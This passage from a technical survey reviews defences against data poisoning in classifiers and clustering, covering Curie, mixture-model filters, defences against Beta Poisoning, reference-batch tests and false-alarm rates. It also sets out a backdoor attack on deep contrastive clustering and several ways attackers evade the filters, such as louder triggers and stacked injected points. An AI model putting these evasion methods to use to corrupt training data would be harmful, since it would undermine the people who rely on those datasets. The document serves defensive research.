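Thebaud and colleagues' defence assumes the opposite, that injected recordings stay close to the class they came from. A network first learns to represent the recordings without seeing any labels. K-means then divides them into 1,000 clusters, and the defender keeps only the recordings whose label is the most common in their cluster. A miscellaneous word labelled "left" should be clustered with other miscellaneous words, where its label is in the minority. In an optional second round, linear discriminant analysis finds the directions that best separate the kept recordings by label, and the defender clusters all the recordings again along them.

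Together, the two rounds of the defence removed 99.7% of the injected recordings and 5.5% of the genuine ones. Without the defence, the classifier mistook 99.75% of miscellaneous words with a clap for "left"; with it, the figure was 0.25%. The defence had to remove nearly all the injected recordings because a few dozen left in the data were enough to make the attack work again. With bridge points, by contrast, removing one point can separate two clusters.

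As the number of clusters rose from 12 to 10,000, the shares of injected and genuine recordings removed both fell. With 12 clusters, each is likely to contain several words, and the defender removes every recording whose label isn't in the majority. With 10,000, a cluster holds fewer than nine recordings on average, so a handful of injected ones can be the majority. With one recording per cluster, every label is in the majority and the defender removes nothing. The trade-off looked best at around 1,000 clusters, but a defender who can't tell which recordings are injected can't measure it.

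Raising the volume of the clap from 10% to 50% defeated the defence, which then removed only 0.02% of the injected recordings and let the attack succeed 99.5% of the time. The recordings probably now clustered by the clap instead of the word, which made "left" the majority label in their clusters. This defence therefore fails when the injected data are strongly separated from the rest, which is the condition Activation Clustering needs.

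Curie (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) is a filter for support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between classes. It first uses DBSCAN to cluster the examples by their features alone. It then appends the label to each example as an extra feature, equal to 0 for one class and ω for the other, and computes the example's average squared distance from members of its own cluster. It removes examples whose average is more than θ standard deviations above the mean for the whole dataset. With θ = 1.645, that would be about 5% of the data if the averages followed a bell curve.

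The weight ω determines how much a wrong label counts. Suppose a share ρ of the examples is injected and D is the average squared distance before the labels are added. An injected example disagrees with about 1 − ρ of its cluster, so the label adds (1 − ρ)ω² to its average. Laishram and Phoha choose ω large enough to multiply the distance by θ, which requires

ω² ≥ (θ − 1)D / (1 − ρ).

(The main text prints θ² − 1, but the appendix derives θ − 1.) Multiplying a distance by 1.645 doesn't put it 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, however, so the formula doesn't guarantee that Curie removes the example. Curie is also vulnerable to masking. By the earlier limit for tight groups, injected examples with identical scores can't exceed the cutoff if they make up more than about 27% of the data.

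The tests stayed far below that level. On 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1, with 5% as many injected images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 85.1% without Curie and was 99.0% with it. On three digits with an injection of 2.8%, accuracy was 91.8% without Curie and 96.1% with it. The paper reports the classifier's performance but not how many injected or genuine images Curie removed. It also describes the method as not very sensitive to ω, although a weight of 10,000 lowered accuracy to 91.7% in a test where the classifier reached 95.7% without Curie.

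Another defence tests whether an example fits another class better than its labelled one. Li, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, fit a separate mixture model to each class and choose the number of components with the BIC. For each component, the algorithm tests moving examples to whichever component of any class gives them the highest probability, then either re-estimating the original component from the examples that remain or deleting it. It makes the change that improves the BIC most and repeats until no change helps. It then removes every example that has ended up outside its labelled class.

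Li and colleagues tested this defence on about 17,500 emails by adding 1,000 to 6,000 real emails with the wrong label, or 5% to 26% of the total. The defence found 81% to 90% of the added emails and wrongly removed 2% to 11% of the genuine ones. On news articles from five discussion groups, it found 78% to 83% of the injected articles and wrongly removed under 2% of the genuine ones. Relabelling each email by its nearest neighbours did worse against large one-sided attacks. Its detection rate fell from 84% to 58% as the number of emails injected into the spam class rose from 1,000 to 6,000, because more of each injected email's neighbours were also injected.

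An earlier version of the mixture defence assumes that the defender knows which class is clean. When Li and colleagues dropped this assumption and ran the defence with each class treated as clean in turn, it found 11% of the injected emails in the largest of these attacks and removed 39% of the genuine ones.

The new defence removed 789 genuine emails even when there was no attack. These were ambiguous messages that a classifier got right only 59% of the time, and removing them slightly raised accuracy on test data. A count of 789 would be 4.5% of the training set, but the paper's table gives a false-positive rate of 1.8%, or about 310 emails. The experiments also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and they don't cover backdoor attacks.

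### Tight groups near the wrong centre

Beta Poisoning is an attack designed to make two classes impossible to separate with a straight boundary. Each injected image is a weighted sum of real images from one class, with the weights adjusted until the result lies where that class is densest. The attacker then labels it as the other class. The injected images end up close together near the mean of the class they were built from.

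*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) proposes four defences based on that pattern. The first flags an image if its average distance to its nearest neighbours, by default the nearest tenth of the dataset, is unusually small. The second flags an image if the most common label among its nearest neighbours changes when the neighbourhood doubles in size. The other two measure how far each image lies from the mean of the opposite class. The third clusters these distances with k-means and flags the images in the cluster with the smallest distances. The fourth, the mean-distance threshold, flags every image whose distance is below a cutoff.

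The tests used two-class problems with 20% injected images. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were injected, and recall is the share of injected images that the defence flagged.

| Defence | MNIST digits: precision, recall | CIFAR-10 photographs: precision, recall | CIFAR-100 photographs: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.97 |
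| Labels of neighbours | 0.55, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.98 | 0.39, 0.95 |
| Clustered distances to the opposite mean | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Mean-distance threshold | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 |

The perfect scores are a best case, because Gulciftci and Gursoy chose the settings for this comparison that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which images are injected. Both tests based on the opposite mean also require knowing which class the attacker imitates. Contamination of 20% favours the first defence, because an injected image's neighbourhood, one tenth of the data, can consist entirely of other injected images. At 5%, at least half of its neighbours would be genuine, and its average distance would rise. The paper leaves attacks designed to evade the four defences to future work.

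### What still works without labels

Most of these tests detect a conflict between an example and its label, which cannot exist in unlabelled data. The mixture defence can detect a spam email labelled as genuine because the email resembles spam. Without the label, the email is an ordinary member of the spam cluster. Reclassification and the majority rule for speech recordings depend on labels in the same way.

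Gulciftci and Gursoy measure distance from the mean of the imitated class because the injected images carry the other label and so can't shift that mean. The mean-distance threshold would also lose this advantage in clustering, where the injected images would join the cluster they imitate and be included in its mean.

One of Curie's experiments comes close to a test without labels. The pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a label weight of 1 adds almost nothing to the distance between two images. With that weight, the classifier's accuracy was 94.8%, slightly below the 95.7% it reached with no filter. Distance within a cluster was therefore useless against these attacks without the label.

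A defender could split each cluster in two and apply the relative size and silhouette rules from Activation Clustering, since their formulas don't use labels. But the separation they measure came from a network trained on labels. When *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* applied the same split to the raw digit images, the split put only 58.6% of the images on the correct side with 10% injected, and 90.8% with 33% injected. Training on labels also hides natural subgroups. The digits 7, 8 and 9 lay close together in the activations when they shared a label, because the network never had to distinguish them. In unlabelled data such subgroups remain, and a split that finds them can score as well as one that finds an attack.

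Of the four defences against Beta Poisoning, only the distance-to-neighbours test doesn't use labels. It flags points that are too close together, whereas most outlier tests flag isolated ones. In the earlier example with genuine points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the three injected points at 100 that raised the silhouette have an average distance of 0 to their two nearest neighbours. Every genuine point has an average of at least 1, so the test can pick out the injected cluster. It misses a bridge point at 5, whose average distance is 3.5. The test would also flag genuine near-duplicates, which are common in malware families, and an attacker could evade it by spreading the injected points out.

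### A backdoor in deep clustering

Attackers can plant a backdoor even when the training data has no labels. Deep contrastive clustering makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains a network to give both versions similar representations and put them in the same cluster. If a small patch survives the alterations, the network learns to rely on it, because matching the patch is an easy way to match the images. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* exploits this by choosing a different patch for each class and pasting it onto some of that class's images. After training, the attacker pastes another class's patch onto an image, which pushes it towards another cluster.

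The table gives clustering accuracy, the percentage of images assigned to the cluster that corresponds to their true class. The first figure is for ordinary images and the second for images with the wrong patch.

| Injected share of training images | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5, 89.0 | 36.6, 36.5 | 74.8, 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9, 86.8 | 40.5, 16.7 | 78.7, 9.3 |
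| 10% | 88.4, 73.3 | 25.1, 10.1 | 76.5, 10.4 |
| 20% | 90.2, 58.4 | 35.1, 7.2 | 74.5, 8.4 |

The patches hardly affect a clean model, so the damage comes from the poisoned training. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changes on ImageNet-10 and STL-10, so a defender who tested only those images would see nothing wrong. On the dog breeds, however, one attack lowered it from 36.6% to 25.1%. The same poisoning method worked on three other clustering networks. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 70.9% on the most robust network and from 89.4% to 28.8% on the least robust.

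Under the threat model, the attacker has no labels, but the main experiments used the true classes to decide which patch went on which image. A real attacker would have to guess the classes, perhaps by clustering the images. Poisoning only one class avoids most of this guessing but does less damage, reducing accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images to 80.5%.

The tests described above have nothing obvious to detect here, because each patched training image probably ends up in the cluster where it belongs and so doesn't conflict with its surroundings. Splitting every cluster in two might separate the patched images from the rest, since the patch influences their representations. The paper didn't try this or any other detector.

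The only defence it tests is repairing the poisoned network. A second network, trained on clean data, acts as a teacher, and the poisoned network learns to reproduce the teacher's cluster assignments on a hand-checked clean sample of about 10% of the images. This raised accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 images from 73.3% to 85.8%, compared with 89.0% for a model that was never poisoned. The repair requires a clean teacher, which the defender could use to cluster the data instead.

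## Reference data, thresholds and false alarms

Repairing the poisoned clustering network took clean data, and most of the alarms described earlier also need some for comparison.

### Two histories, one dataset

Miller and colleagues call the detection of poisoning in unsupervised learning "extremely challenging, and possibly ill-posed", meaning the data may not contain enough information to tell whether it was poisoned. A good clustering algorithm should find every cluster in a batch, including an inauthentic one.

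Suppose an analyst clusters 1,000 malware samples by their web traffic and finds a new group of 50. Criminals may have released a new malware family, and honeypots in several countries may have caught 50 infections. Or one person may have submitted 50 variants of a program that imitates such traffic, so that analysts waste time on a family that doesn't exist. Both histories can produce the same 1,000 rows of numbers, and then silhouettes, overlaps and distances are also the same, because they depend only on those rows. A test that flags such a group 90% of the time will therefore flag 90% of the fake families and 90% of the matching real ones.

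Some injections can still be detected. A pattern that genuine data would rarely produce is evidence of an attack, but the analyst needs some knowledge of genuine data to judge how rare the pattern is. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about labelled images. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on, even though a cat in a hat is a plausible training picture. They argue that every defence against backdoors assumes something about the clean data or the attack, and fails when the assumption is false.

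Miller and colleagues make an exception for highly unusual clusters, which are much more scattered than the others, lie much farther from them or have odd feature distributions, such as unusually many yes-or-no features that are nearly always "yes". An analyst can look for these signs without earlier data, but the attacker controls all of them.

If there is no clean batch for comparison, Miller and colleagues consider inspection by a human analyst the most promising approach, perhaps with information from outside the data. In the malware example, upload records could help show whether samples were injected, because 50 samples from one account look different from 50 samples from separate honeypots. The attacker would then need many accounts to avoid detection. Inspecting only the samples is less reliable, since attacks such as *Sonic* are designed to get past a human reader.

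### Comparing a new batch with a reference batch

The other approach Miller and colleagues recommend uses a reference batch, which is earlier or separately collected data believed to contain no injected points. The defender tests whether the new batch contains a cluster that the reference batch lacks.

Soleimani and Miller (2015), in *ATD*, built such a test for text. It uses a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. The test works as follows:

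1. Fit the topic model to normal documents.
2. Find the document in the new batch that the model fits worst, and add others that seem to share a new topic with it.
3. Score the group by how much an extra topic improves the model's fit (the gain in log-likelihood).
4. Build B artificial groups from held-out normal documents with similar lengths and topics, and score them the same way.
5. Compute p = (number of artificial groups with a higher score + 1)/(B + 1). If p is small, report the group, remove it and search again.

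In one experiment, the model was trained on 7,973 newsgroup posts, none of them about hockey or the Middle East. The new batch had 2,277 posts on familiar topics, 149 on hockey and 109 on the Middle East. The test found a group of 115 posts, 98% of them about hockey, and a group of 100, 90% of them about the Middle East. It then stopped because the next candidate group had a p-value of 0.20. Methods that scored posts one at a time did much worse, probably because only about 1% of the vocabulary distinguished each new topic.

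The p-values may be too small, though, because the algorithm searches the whole batch for the strangest group but doesn't search for the strangest artificial group. Clean data could therefore produce p-values below a threshold of 0.01 more than 1% of the time. This caused no false alarms in the three experiments, where the remaining candidates had p-values between 0.11 and 0.34.

A defender could build a similar test from cluster measurements. She would cluster both batches with the same method and settings, then pair each new cluster with the reference cluster that has the nearest centroid. Any unpaired cluster may contain injected data. For each pair, she would compare size, spread, overlap with other clusters and mean silhouette. Size can reveal injections that improve the other measurements. In the earlier example, three points injected at 1 made no validity index worse, but they raised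 their cluster's share of the data from half to two thirds.

To set the threshold, she would draw many clean batches from the reference data and repeat the whole comparison on each. Forty clusters with four measurements each make 160 comparisons. If each independently had a 1% false-alarm rate, a clean batch would have an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. She should scale each measurement by its normal variation, record the largest change in each clean batch, and choose a threshold that only 1% of those batches exceed. Drawing points without replacement is better, because duplicates raise silhouettes and shorten the distances between neighbours.

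### Natural drift

Batches drawn from one day's data don't show how much the data change from day to day. Suppose a cluster holds 10% of the genuine points, and an attacker adds 100 points to it in a batch of 10,000, raising its share to 10.9%. If random sampling were the only source of variation, the share would have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch this attack about two times in three.

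If the true share also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the same test would raise a false alarm on about 70% of clean days. To bring that rate back to 1%, the test would have to allow changes of about 5.2 percentage points. The attacker could then add roughly 600 data points before the expected share crossed the threshold.

The defender can measure this variation only by collecting clean batches on many different days. If she uses the formula for p above, with whole batches in place of artificial groups, she needs at least 99 clean batches, because p cannot reach 0.01 with fewer. She could also keep replacing the reference batch with recent data, but then an attacker can shift it gradually, as in the attacks on moving centroids.

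### A contaminated reference

The reference batch may itself contain outliers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied a test that gives each new point an outlier score s and computes

p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s)/(n + 1),

where n is the number of reference points. The test flags the point if p is at most α. With a clean reference from the same source, the false-alarm rate is at most α.

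Ordinary outliers in the reference usually have high scores, so they make new outliers look less exceptional. On six image collections with 5% contamination and α = 1%, the actual false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%. A clean reference would have caught nearly twice as many outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the reference also removed genuine points, which raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Having a person label the 50 highest-scoring points and deleting only the true outliers worked better. It kept the false-alarm rate at 0.8% and caught about 1.8 times as many outliers as the uncleaned reference. Labelling 50 points chosen at random and using only the clean ones didn't work, because p can't fall below about 2% with so few points.

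Bashari and colleagues don't consider deliberate contamination, which could need far fewer points to weaken the test. If an attacker plants ten points in a reference batch of 1,000, later injected points with the same score get a p-value of at least 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, so a test with a 1% threshold would miss all of them. The cluster comparison would also miss an inauthentic cluster that was already in the reference, because the cluster in the new data would match it.

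### Stability as a substitute

A defender without a reference batch might test whether the clustering is stable by drawing random halves of the data, clustering each half and checking how often the same groups appear. This tests stability only under random changes, so the earlier warning from Biggio and colleagues also applies.

The check can reveal when a single injected point joins two dense clusters under single linkage, because about half of the random half-samples leave that point out, and in those the clusters separate. An attacker can defeat the check by placing five points at the same position. Only one sample in 32 would leave out all five, so the merged cluster would look stable. A compact inauthentic cluster of 100 points is already stable, since about 50 of its points appear in each half.

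Unstable clusters aren't good evidence of an attack either. Hennig cites earlier work that attributes instability mainly to ambiguous structure in the data, and genuine groups that nearly touch are ambiguous even when no data has been injected.

### Most flagged points may be genuine

Even a detector with low error rates can flag mostly genuine points if injected points are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 points are injected, and the detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 injected points and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged points, about 15%, are injected.

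The table shows how this share depends on the contamination fraction. The detector catches 90% of injected points throughout.

| Contamination fraction | Injected share of flagged points, 5% false alarms | Injected share of flagged points, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 3% | 36% | 74% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |

Attacks on clustering often fall in the upper rows. Injecting 0.2% was enough to break up the digit clusters, and Biggio and colleagues found 3% sufficient for malware. The same arithmetic applies to alarms about whole batches. If attackers tamper with one batch in a hundred, about 15% of alarms are correct at these error rates.

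### Whose data the defender removes

False alarms aren't spread evenly across the data. A detector can wrongly flag most of a small genuine group that differs from the rest, even when the overall false-alarm rate is low.

Miller and colleagues documented such a case with Activation Clustering. An attacker had hidden a backdoor in images labelled as birds by changing a single pixel. In one test, the defence discarded 1,800 of the 5,000 genuine bird images, a false-alarm rate of 36% for that class. It raised no false alarms in the other classes, so the overall rate was 3.6%.

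In the newsgroup experiment, the test correctly reported the posts about hockey and the Middle East as new, but these posts were genuine. A defender who took the report as proof of poisoning and deleted both clusters would have removed about three quarters of the hockey posts and four fifths of the Middle East posts. It would be safer to set a flagged cluster aside until someone has checked where it came from.

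### What a fair test must report

Researchers can test a detector fairly by staging attacks on data whose clean clustering they know. They should report results for several contamination fractions, including some below 1%. A test with 20% injected points, like the one used to evaluate the defences against Beta Poisoning, shows little about attacks that need far fewer.

The attacker in the test should know the detector, its threshold and, in the worst case, the reference batch, because attackers can design points to pass a known filter. Mohus and Li recommend testing defences at several levels of attacker knowledge, since a defence that works at one level may fail at another.

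The researchers also have to run the detector on clean data. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023), which assumes that the defender has a small clean validation set, states that the detector should ideally flag nothing in any class. For clustering, the clean data should include batches from later dates and batches with a genuine new group, and the researchers should report the false-alarm rate for each cluster. A detection rate means little without these rates. Miller and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defence at a setting that removed half of the genuine images. It caught 44% of the injected images with the faintest trigger, so removing half of all images at random would have caught slightly more.

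Finally, the researchers should remove the flagged points, recluster the rest and compare the result with the clean clustering. Detection rates alone can't predict how well the two will match. Activation Clustering detected 62% of the images with the faintest trigger, but the backdoor apparently still worked more than half the time after the network was retrained without the detected images. The comparison should count as errors any genuine points that the detector removed, because otherwise a detector could score well by deleting every cluster that is hard to recover.
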